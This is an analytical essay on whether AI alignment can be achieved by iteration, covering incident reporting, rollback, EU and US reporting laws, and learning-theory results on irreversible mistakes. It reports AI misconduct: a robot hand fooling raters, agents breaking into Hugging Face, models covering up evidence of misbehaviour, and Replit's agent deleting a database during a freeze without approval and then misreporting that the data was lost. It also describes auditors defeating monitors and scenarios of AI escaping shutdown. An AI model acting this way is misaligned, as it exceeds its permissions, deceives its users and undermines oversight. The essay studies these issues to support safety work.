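In 2017, OpenAI reported that it had trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball.

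The mechanism is real, but it hides a problem only from the people and measures that training uses. The executive could still read his customers' letters. In the case of the April 2025 flattery update, the A/B test missed the fault, as Wentworth would expect, but users' written complaints exposed it because training had not yet taught the model to avoid provoking them. A company would slowly lose this protection if it turned every complaint into training data, and would keep more of it if it left some sources of evidence out of training.

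Wentworth anticipates the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He agrees, and says these problems often come out only after a disaster. He argues that humanity survived because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. That may be right, but then his argument about hidden problems still depends on the premise that AI could be far more destructive than anything before it.

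### Not knowing what to look for

Even when nobody hides a problem, people may not know to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works, and the inventor shares the plans online. The design is also easy to turn into a bomb, and the AI would have told him so if he had asked, but he never did. Testing the generator would not have led him to ask, because it has no fault. The danger comes from what other people can do with the plans, which he can't take back.

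Asking an AI what questions to ask helps only if people can judge the answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, charcoal and brimstone. One AI tells him the powder will explode, and another tells him the ceremony lets the enemy see inside his walls. The lord can't settle the question by argument, because he would need centuries of chemistry to follow it. He could test the powder by making some himself, but that would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of a machine he has no reason to trust.

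Harm can also go unnoticed because it is delayed. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed what lead did to people over decades. Those effects were discovered after whole populations had been exposed. Wentworth concedes that anything capable of causing extinction ought to be more noticeable than lead, but he argues that something slow might first make people more aggressive or less intelligent, and so less able to handle a later, obvious danger. He doesn't claim that this is likely.

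A company that consults safety experts still has to judge which experts are good. People who know little about software struggle to tell good programmers from bad ones, and the same is true in most fields. If a company can't tell that it has chosen the wrong experts, it can't improve its choice by trying again.

The last failure Wentworth describes concerns goals and comes from a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But trial and error won't work for someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because they have no quick way to check whether they have succeeded.

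Christiano feared that society would get steadily better at improving whatever it can measure, such as reported crime or company profits. For a while, people would notice when the measures no longer matched what they cared about, and would improve them. As the systems grew more complex, fixing the measures would itself come to depend on trial and error with easily measured goals. People could lose control of their future this way without any single event that everyone recognised as a failure.

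This is a harder form of Cornelissen's objection to Popper, because here the aim is unclear and powerful systems are also pushing people towards a substitute for it. It is also the part of Wentworth's essay that tests can do least to address. But it applies to some errors more than others. A company knows it doesn't want its agents to break into other people's computers, and it can learn from a break-in without first deciding what makes a good life.

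### What can people learn before the critical try?

In a 2022 response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, Christiano agreed that alignment must succeed on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can learn nothing useful about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which he rejected. Researchers can build small models that fail in relevant ways, try to understand what happens inside them and test which remedies work, as in any other science.

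The history of surgery gives some support to each side. Surgeons practised heart transplants on dogs for years before Christiaan Barnard performed the first transplant between two people, in December 1967. The patient would get no second chance if the operation failed, and practice on animals had taught Barnard how to do it. The new heart worked, but the patient died of pneumonia after 18 days, his immune system weakened by the drugs that prevented rejection.

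So Christiano denies the premise about weaker systems, at least in its strong form, but he grants that AI differs from other engineering. A bridge builder who ignores a problem usually ends up with a fallen bridge. Early AI failures may be mild enough that a company can patch them and build the next system without solving the underlying problem. Nobody can be sure which small failures resemble the large one, either. Christiano concludes that this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

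This seems the better view of the science. The strong claim requires weak and powerful systems to have almost nothing in common, which nobody has shown. But his concession is large, because it leaves in place the premise that someone will run the dangerous system too soon. If that premise is true, it helps little that a more patient society could have learned what it needed.

### How many attempts fit before the deadline?

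Commenters on Wentworth's essay objected to its division of futures into those where iteration works and those where it fails. They thought iteration usually works to some degree, and that the important question is how many attempts people can make before a deadline.

A simple formula makes the objection clearer. Suppose that developers have *T* months before the first critical try, that each round of release, discovery and repair takes *c* months, and that each round has a chance *p* of fixing the decisive fault. The chance of fixing it in time is

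1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*c*)

If developers have 48 months and each six-month round has a one in five chance of success, they get eight attempts and an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If faults take so long to appear that each round lasts two years, developers get only two attempts and the chance falls to 36%. With six-month rounds but only 24 months, the chance is 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show why slowing down and detecting faults sooner can substitute for each other.

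The commenters are right about many faults, and their objection turns a yes-or-no question into one that people can partly measure. Wentworth's argument still holds when *p* is zero, either because the fault produces no sign before the critical try or because training has removed every sign. Developers can then repeat the loop any number of times without getting closer to fixing the fault. More time helps only if they use it to find another way to detect the fault.

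### Harms's attempt to imagine success

Harms (2025) considered the opposite case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. Max Harms works on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and has proposed training AI to have this as its only goal. Wentworth had challenged the proposal and pointed him to the 2022 essay. Both think the plan would probably fail, but Harms doubts that anyone can know this, whereas Wentworth is sure of it.

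Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, a character from his novel *Red Heart*, who is roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people working together quickly. Her developers have trained her on examples of accepting correction, such as shutting down when told to and reporting other copies of herself that suggest scheming. The examples contain mistakes, so she has learned a slightly wrong version of the goal. But she thinks in language that people can read, her developers decide how many copies run and how fast, and specialists examine her inner workings and set traps for her. One wise and careful man is in charge. Harms asks whether this man and his staff could use the flawed but mostly cooperative system to find and remove its own flaws.

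Harms goes through Wentworth's five failures and finds that all of them could happen to Yunna. She might learn to produce text about how correctable she is, and so manipulate people without meaning to. If the staff asked her to help work out what correctability means, training might reward her for being persuasive about it. Harms still doesn't think failure is certain. Careful people might notice a jump in ability and stop, and a system trained to report its own faults would help people look for them. He also thinks that willingness to accept correction is a simpler target than human values as a whole, so a group of sceptical philosophers might be able to define it.

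He then puts rough numbers on this, grouping the five failures into three. He gives capability jumps a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50% and confusion about the goal 70%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms describes the estimate as thinking out loud, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the three problems are independent. If the same excellent team would avoid all three or none, the chance of success could be as high as 30%. If avoiding one problem made another more likely, the chance could be close to zero. The estimate is best read as showing that he thinks most of the trouble comes from not knowing what to aim for.

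Harms therefore does not dispute most of the case for danger. He argues only that experience with a weaker system may help make it safer, and he assumes a project far more careful than any company facing competitors is likely to run. By putting a paragon in charge, he has already set aside much of the premise that someone will go ahead too soon.

A reply beneath the essay, apparently from Wentworth, disputes that Yunna would help. Training can reward her for saying that she has searched her own mind for bad intentions, but it can't directly reward the search, because nobody sees it. If a convincing report is easier to produce than an honest one, training will favour the convincing report.

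Harms answers with the analogy of a student learning algebra. A teacher rewards right answers, and a sceptic points out that the student may be cheating or may know only a few tricks. The teacher can watch for hidden devices, leave the room, set harder problems and ask for an essay on the principles. No single test proves that the student understands algebra, but each one the student passes makes it more likely that they do. Harms admits that goals are harder to test than abilities, especially if the student knows that someone is watching, so he would try to convince isolated copies of Yunna that nobody was watching them.

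The reply apparently from Wentworth rejects this whole way of reasoning. According to the reply, people who measure a stand-in for something they can't observe directly usually misunderstand how the two are connected. The result then has only a "coinflip" chance of moving their opinion in the right direction, and they would do better to ignore it.

Their dispute is mainly about how much evidence a test result provides about an AI's goals. If an AI with good goals is 10% more likely to pass a given test than one that is faking, passing fifty independent tests multiplies the odds in favour of good goals by more than a hundred. If both are equally likely to pass, the fifty results provide no evidence. And if all fifty tests share a weakness, such as a clue that lets the AI recognise it is being tested, together they provide little more evidence than one.

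"Coinflip" is too strong as a general rule. Doctors rely on stand-ins such as blood pressure, which they have checked against what later happened to their patients. Harms has a harder task because he needs tests with different weaknesses and a way to know that the weaknesses differ. Nobody can check those tests against what happens after the critical try until it is too late to use the answer.

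## The case for building the conditions in advance

A third position, distinct from Wildavsky's and Goodin's, holds that whether people can safely learn about a technology by trial and error depends partly on how they design it and the institutions around it. They can make its mistakes easier to survive, notice and trace if they start before the mistakes happen. Wildavsky and Goodin argued over which technologies are safe to learn about this way, much as if the answer for each were fixed.

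### Collingridge and the cheap mistake

David Collingridge developed this idea in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) from a problem of timing. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 a government could have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today everyone can see the pollution, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

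Collingridge shared Popper's doubts about prediction, so he wanted decisions to be easy to correct later rather than relying on better forecasts. He wrote that a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon remove at little expense. Goodin set similar conditions for deciding whether to try a technology at all, while Collingridge used his to choose between ways of building one.

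Collingridge admitted that correctable decisions are expensive, and Croy's main objection is that nobody can know early on how expensive they will be. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't have worked out what it would cost to monitor. The certainty that mistakes will happen also doesn't justify paying to catch them, since they may be trivial. Croy thinks people facing an urgent problem, such as finding a cure for AIDS, may reasonably give up some flexibility for speed. He thinks it is enough for some of the options under development to be correctable.

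The objection is a good argument against a rule that every technology must be as correctable as possible. It is weaker when a precaution requires few resources and works against many kinds of mistake. For example, OpenAI didn't need to foresee that GPT-4o would flatter users in April 2025 to benefit from having kept the previous version.

### Recombinant DNA

Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had fairly sensible strategies for controlling dangerous technologies, though they often applied them incompletely. The two researchers had expected to find that regulators had done this badly. Regulators tried to prevent the worst accidents and to limit the damage from any that still happened. They sometimes assumed the worst when they were unsure how bad a danger was. They tested for harm instead of waiting for it to appear, chose which risks to study first, and adjusted the rules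 as they learned.

Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genetic material from one organism into another, shows how these strategies work together. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that altered bacteria would escape and start an epidemic. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required stronger containment for riskier work. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would probably do little harm.

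Researchers also tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. The mice did not become infected. As reassuring evidence accumulated, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines. By the late 1980s biologists had run thousands of experiments without any known health problem. Morone and Woodhouse thought the burden of proof had moved to those who still considered the research unreasonably dangerous.

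The good record doesn't show that the precautions were necessary, because the bacteria may have been harmless all along. But if the fear had been justified, starting with strict rules would probably have kept the first accidents small. Since it apparently wasn't, scientists lost mainly time and convenience.

Even then, some observers doubted that laboratory experience would carry over to industrial vats or to organisms released outdoors. What developers learn from a weak AI system may likewise not carry over to a powerful one. Some AI agents have also looked for ways out of their test environments, a problem the bacteria did not pose.

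### What each measure is for

Limited access and rollback make AI failures easier to survive. Staging the rollout and keeping the agent away from payment systems both limit the damage it can do before anyone finds a fault. Rollback is less useful when the harm continues without the model, as it does after an agent leaks a private file.

Monitoring and incident reporting help people notice errors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers monitor their systems in layers. Fast filters check what goes into and comes out of a model, slower classifiers recheck suspicious cases, and periodic reviews of old logs may find patterns that the earlier checks missed. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises a guide from Spain's AI supervisor on turning monitoring data into indicators with automatic alerts.

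An indicator covers only what someone thought to measure, and OpenAI had no indicator for flattery. So companies also need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Activity logs, agent identifiers and retained model versions help people trace a failure. A log records what an agent read, what it wrote while reasoning and what it did with its tools. An identifier is a label an agent carries when it acts on other people's systems, so the owner of a website can find out which agent visited and who was running it. A retained version lets investigators put the same model in a similar situation and see whether it does the same thing.

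These measures can conflict. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted access to it. That may have been sensible containment, but it also prevented outside investigators from querying the model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

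### What an investigator needs

Someone investigating an agent's failure has to decide which records to ask for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the conditions and management decisions behind it. The paper divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are fixed features such as the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as unclear instructions, broken tools and misleading web pages. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes while working, such as overlooking a message or misunderstanding a request.

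One failure can have causes of all three kinds. Suppose an agent visits a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter such instructions is a system factor. The developer could improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent could block the page. Investigators who look for a single root cause might miss one of these fixes.

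In another example, a shop's agent usually looks up customers' past orders and gives them good advice. Sometimes it gives only generic advice, because the order system limits how many requests it accepts and sometimes rejects the agent's. Nobody could tell this from the conversation alone, so a customer might blame the model.

Investigators need activity logs, information about the agent's tools, documents describing how the developer built the system, and access to the system itself. Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain any of this because they rely mostly on public information, which excludes an agent's browsing history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in the incident report and having companies keep the rest, to hand over if an investigator asks. In most cases, the most private records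 would then stay with the company.

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a post on 28 July 2026 proposing that companies systematically log incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions. It also proposed that independent researchers investigate the worst incidents, or at least closely review the investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 such incidents at several companies.

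The investigators would first work out what the agents did. They would ask which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in training by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded this behaviour. They would also ask whether the company's planned fix would deal with the cause or only the symptom.

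Answering those questions requires a lot of access. METR wants investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally the company would also run ablation tests, in which it removes part of the training data and retrains the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. The logic is the same as undoing a software change, but retraining a model is far more expensive than rolling back a website.

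METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, the company may have released a successor trained in much the same way. Narrower early investigations could establish the basic facts sooner, though they would probably leave the cause in training unresolved. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate four incidents involving its models.

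### Learning and blame

Companies and their staff may not want anyone to have these records. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They identified seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system must make: its purpose, who reports to whom, what type of incident counts, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

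The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other design choices. A system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them, but it rarely does both well, because a person who might lose a licence or pay a fine has a reason not to report failures. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

American aviation does this. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, runs a voluntary system where people in aviation can report mistakes and near misses. NASA can keep their names confidential, and they receive some protection from legal consequences. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't punish anyone. Airlines have an incentive to take part in its investigations because they gain access to the findings.

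Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people when knowledge of a harm is scattered. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres may each know part of what happened when a pesticide causes harm. Knowledge of AI harms can be at least as scattered, but not every developer gives the public a way to report them.

Aviation's approach to reporting may transfer imperfectly to AI. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, but someone who takes bad advice from an AI model may never find out, and so can't report it even if reporting is safe.

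### What the reporting laws require

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted laws requiring incident reports about general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York has since adopted one too. The European and American rules stood as follows in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
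| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Learning of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models who have signed it | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use |
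| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to hire people or run critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains that a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or finds such a link reasonably likely. The deadlines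 in the table are the latest it may report. It can send an incomplete report before finishing its investigation and add the rest later.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because governments weren't ready. Forkast reported that in June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that would enforce the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and those built into products such as machinery follow in August 2028. The postponed chapter includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is outside that chapter, but its duty seems to have little practical effect until those rules apply.

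A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, which adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the Omnibus, the AI Office will also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receive serious incident reports about them.

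OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

California's law requires developers to report some events that have harmed nobody. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But a developer must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. If an agent escaped its developer's control for a week without killing or injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

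New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law would have tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. That threshold would have made it hard to learn from smaller failures.

### Failures that nobody can report

Under all four rules, the time limit starts when a company learns something. A critic can object that the rules therefore miss the failures that most need attention, those that nobody has noticed or connected to an AI system. DES shows how serious this could be. If a law in 1950 had required doctors to report any cancer they suspected the drug of causing, every doctor could have obeyed it for more than fifteen years without filing a report, first because the cancers hadn't appeared and then because nobody suspected the drug.

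The objection is stronger about noticing failures than about tracing them. Under Article 73, a provider needs only a reasonable suspicion that its system was involved to report an incident. It doesn't have to know the root cause, which an investigation may find after the report. But someone still has to suspect the right system, and sometimes no single system is to blame. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. They cite pricing software at German petrol stations, where programs that reacted to one another pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers, even though each program could have been working as its owner intended.

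A duty to report only known failures can also give companies a reason not to look for them. A company that searches hard will find more failures, and may look less safe than a rival that hardly searches. This is similar to Wentworth's story about the executive who rewarded programmers when a dashboard showed few problems.

Requiring reports of near misses would help. The AI Act's definition leaves them out, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although other dangerous industries have such systems. Near misses can be valuable because they usually outnumber disasters. If fifty near misses came before each serious harm, and people had an independent one-in-twenty chance of noticing each, they would have about a 92% chance of noticing at least one in time. But if all fifty look like success, the chances are not independent, and people will miss them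 all.

Audits can take place before an incident. In October 2026 METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. Auditors who stage misbehaviour know how much of it took place, so they can work out how much the monitors missed. They can't work this out from ordinary operation, because they don't know how many failures went unnoticed. However, staged tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the auditors can think of.

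Compulsory logs also let a company record everything an agent does without knowing which part will matter, then search the records once someone suspects a problem. Anthropic scanned past transcripts for similar cases after four incidents in which its model Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that should have been offline. The scan found the four again and no other case as severe. A scan with an even chance of catching each incident would catch all four only about one time in sixteen, so this one was probably better than that at finding incidents of this kind. It may have been much worse at finding other kinds of failure.

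Logs help only if companies keep them for longer than it takes to notice an error. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the GitHub fault, which went unnoticed for thirteen days, but a harm as slow to appear as that of DES would take many times longer to notice. The EU has also postponed the part of the Act that contains the logging rules. Even when logs are kept, an agent may tamper with them. In another post that October, METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring and logging tools as security-critical systems, because AI models had begun to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

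Some failures will get past near-miss reports, audits and logs because nobody inside the company would recognise them as failures. The code of practice partly addresses this problem by asking developers to consider looking for incidents in news reports, social media and research, and to tell outsiders how to report them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues wanted similar reporting routes for users, researchers and whistleblowers under Article 73, but the draft guidelines did not provide them.

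### The costs

Someone has to read all these reports and alerts. Sidhu and colleagues note that more sensitive monitors give staff more false alarms to check, and that a wider duty to report burdens the authorities as well as the companies. A regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, so adding reports can eventually make serious failures harder to notice. Some of the work is duplicated, since one failure may have to be reported to several authorities. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks for a single entry point for incident reports, which would save money without hiding anything.

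Privacy is harder to protect, because the most useful records are often the most personal. A log that explains why an agent gave someone dangerous medical advice will probably contain that person's medical history. Companies can remove names, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information. Keeping logs longer makes it easier to trace failures that develop slowly, but it also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

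Giving investigators wider access adds to the same risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier that year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds transcripts from several AI companies would be a more tempting target than one that holds only a key, and would need to spend more on security.

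## Which AI failures can be survived and undone

The table grades AI failures by what people can do about them afterwards. For example, restoring an earlier model stopped ChatGPT's flattery, but restoring a model can't retrieve a leaked file.

| Grade | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Undone by restoring an earlier model | The GPT-4o flattery update | Bring back the old version |
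| Recoverable at a cost | A coding agent deletes a company's database | Restore or rebuild what was lost |
| Final for the victim | A death, or leaked medical records | Prevent the next case |
| Beyond recall | Stolen model weights, or a released pathogen | Limit the damage while copies spread |
| End of correction | An AI system nobody can switch off, or a government nobody can remove | Little or nothing |

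The order reflects how much people can still correct, not how much harm they suffer. A plane crash that kills 300 people is far worse than the theft of a harmless AI model, but the theft is harder to correct. Investigators can study the crash and airlines can ground other planes of the same type, while nobody can retrieve the stolen copies of the model.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

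The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that this was wrong and that Replit's rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback would reverse database changes.

The data was recoverable, but Lemkin might have lost it by believing the agent's claim that it wasn't. He later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the claim. When an agent has just done damage by ignoring instructions, its account is poor evidence of whether people can repair that damage.

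Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live products, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. These changes limit what an agent can destroy, even if it is no more obedient than before.

*Remediation* describes a similar case that Vanlightly came across a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI coding agent deleted a user's files. When an agent works on someone's own computer, there may be no rollback function. The same mistake can then take an afternoon to fix or be permanent, depending on whether anyone kept a copy.

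### Harm that outlasts the model

Suppose a hospital's AI system misreads a scan, and a patient dies of a cancer that doctors could have treated. The hospital can recheck other scans and the developer can correct the system, but as with DES, these steps help only later patients.

Data leaks are often just as irreversible, though less terrible. A person can cancel a card after its number leaks, but can't make leaked psychiatric records private again, because deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies.

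Copies are an even bigger problem when the leaked file is an AI model. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, a language model, with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A developer that finds a fault in a model running on its own computers can correct the fault for every user at once. If the weights are public, the correction reaches only people who choose to install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old version.

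A released pathogen is harder to contain than stolen model weights because it copies itself, while the weights do nothing until someone runs them. Society could probably still respond to many pathogens with quarantine and vaccines, and learn how to prevent the next release.

A failure can't be corrected if it takes away people's power to respond. An AI system might copy itself widely and block every attempt to shut it down. Or a small group might use AI to replace soldiers, police and officials, so that the group no longer depended on anyone who could refuse an order. Such a government would fail Popper's test, because nobody could remove it. Cloudflare's staff were locked out of some of their own tools for a while during the 2025 outage, but in these cases people would lose control permanently.

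A failure can be unsurvivable in this sense even if nobody dies. People might understand exactly what went wrong but have no way to act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try is about failures this severe.

### The same fault in a stronger system

How serious a failure is depends on what the system can do as well as on what is wrong with it. For example, if a test environment that was supposed to be offline had internet access, the mistake would have had no consequences with an early chatbot that could only write text, and perhaps nobody would have found it.

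By 2026, leaks from test environments had consequences, as the four incidents involving Claude and the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If a later agent could copy its own weights to computers elsewhere, the same kind of leak could lead to a failure that people could not undo. If the agent could also stop people from shutting those copies down, the leak could leave them unable to correct failures at all. A company may be able to estimate from past experience how often its test environments leak, but not how much damage the next leak will do.

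Access matters too, and developers have more control over it. Replit's agent could delete live data only because it could reach the live database, so separating that database from the development database makes the same mistake less harmful. Capability can also help with repair, since a model good at finding security holes can help defenders close them. But defenders need that model before an attacker has an equally good one.

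### Two buttons

A learner can find out by experience which actions to avoid if it can switch after a bad choice. Suppose it faces the same two identical-looking buttons every day, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. The learner can try either button on the first day and use the better one from then on. It loses at most 1 in total, so its average loss over *T* days is at most 1/*T*, which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

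*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no information before it acts, and it can't use what it learns afterwards because its first choice is permanent.

The learner could refuse to press anything, which is safe but earns nothing. Let *a* be the probability that it ever presses the left button first, and *b* the probability that it presses the right one first. The fatal button could be either of them. In the worse case for the learner,

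chance of disaster = max(*a*, *b*)

chance of success = min(*a*, *b*)

The guaranteed chance of success therefore can't exceed one half or the chance of disaster in that same case, even with more computing power or a longer deadline. To be certain of surviving, the learner has to set both *a* and *b* to zero, and then it never earns anything.

Engineers can usually tell a dangerous option from a safe one before trying either, using physics, simulations and animal tests. The example of the two identical buttons shows only that a learner that relies solely on its own trials can't guarantee both survival and good performance. Wildavsky was right that people without experience must fall back on theory, and in this example only theory could help.

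### Asking someone who knows

A learner can also ask someone who already knows which actions are catastrophic. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that, in each round, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of these probabilities, so a low average risk isn't enough. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds.

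The first result is that, in the worst case, the learner becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This holds even if the mentor would never cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe, and the learner can't use the mentor's answer in one region to work out which action is safe in another. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 regions, a million rounds are spread evenly over them, and the learner asks the mentor 1,000 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 regions, so it guesses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. If each wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about one in 77,000.

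The second result is better, but it needs more assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow one of a known set of patterns that a learner could pick up from experience if mistakes did no lasting harm. Advice must also carry over between similar situations. Using the mentor's advice for situation *x*′ in situation *x* must change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between them, for some constant *L*. Finally, the learner must be able to tell how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

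Given all this, Plaut and colleagues describe a learner that keeps a weighted list of patterns the mentor might be following. It usually acts on one of these patterns, but occasionally asks the mentor at random to update the weights. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended that action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of rounds grows, the learner becomes almost as safe as its mentor, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

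The 2025 paper extends this to a learner that must also do useful work, in a world that never resets after a mistake. But the improvement can be extremely slow. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the bound on how often the learner asks falls roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of rounds. With *n* = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound is still about 53% after a million rounds and reaches 10% only after 10²² rounds. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations.

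The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. An experienced surgeon can advise a surgical robot because earlier surgeons made the mistakes and passed on what they learned. Nobody has that kind of experience with an AI system more capable than any before it. The learner must also ask for help. Replit's agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted the database without getting any.

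### How little a clean record proves

A company that can't find a mentor might point to its record instead. Suppose that its agent has completed *n* tasks without a disaster. If the tasks are independent and each has the same probability *p* of disaster, the chance of a record this clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If *p* were large, such a record would be surprising. The chance of it falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

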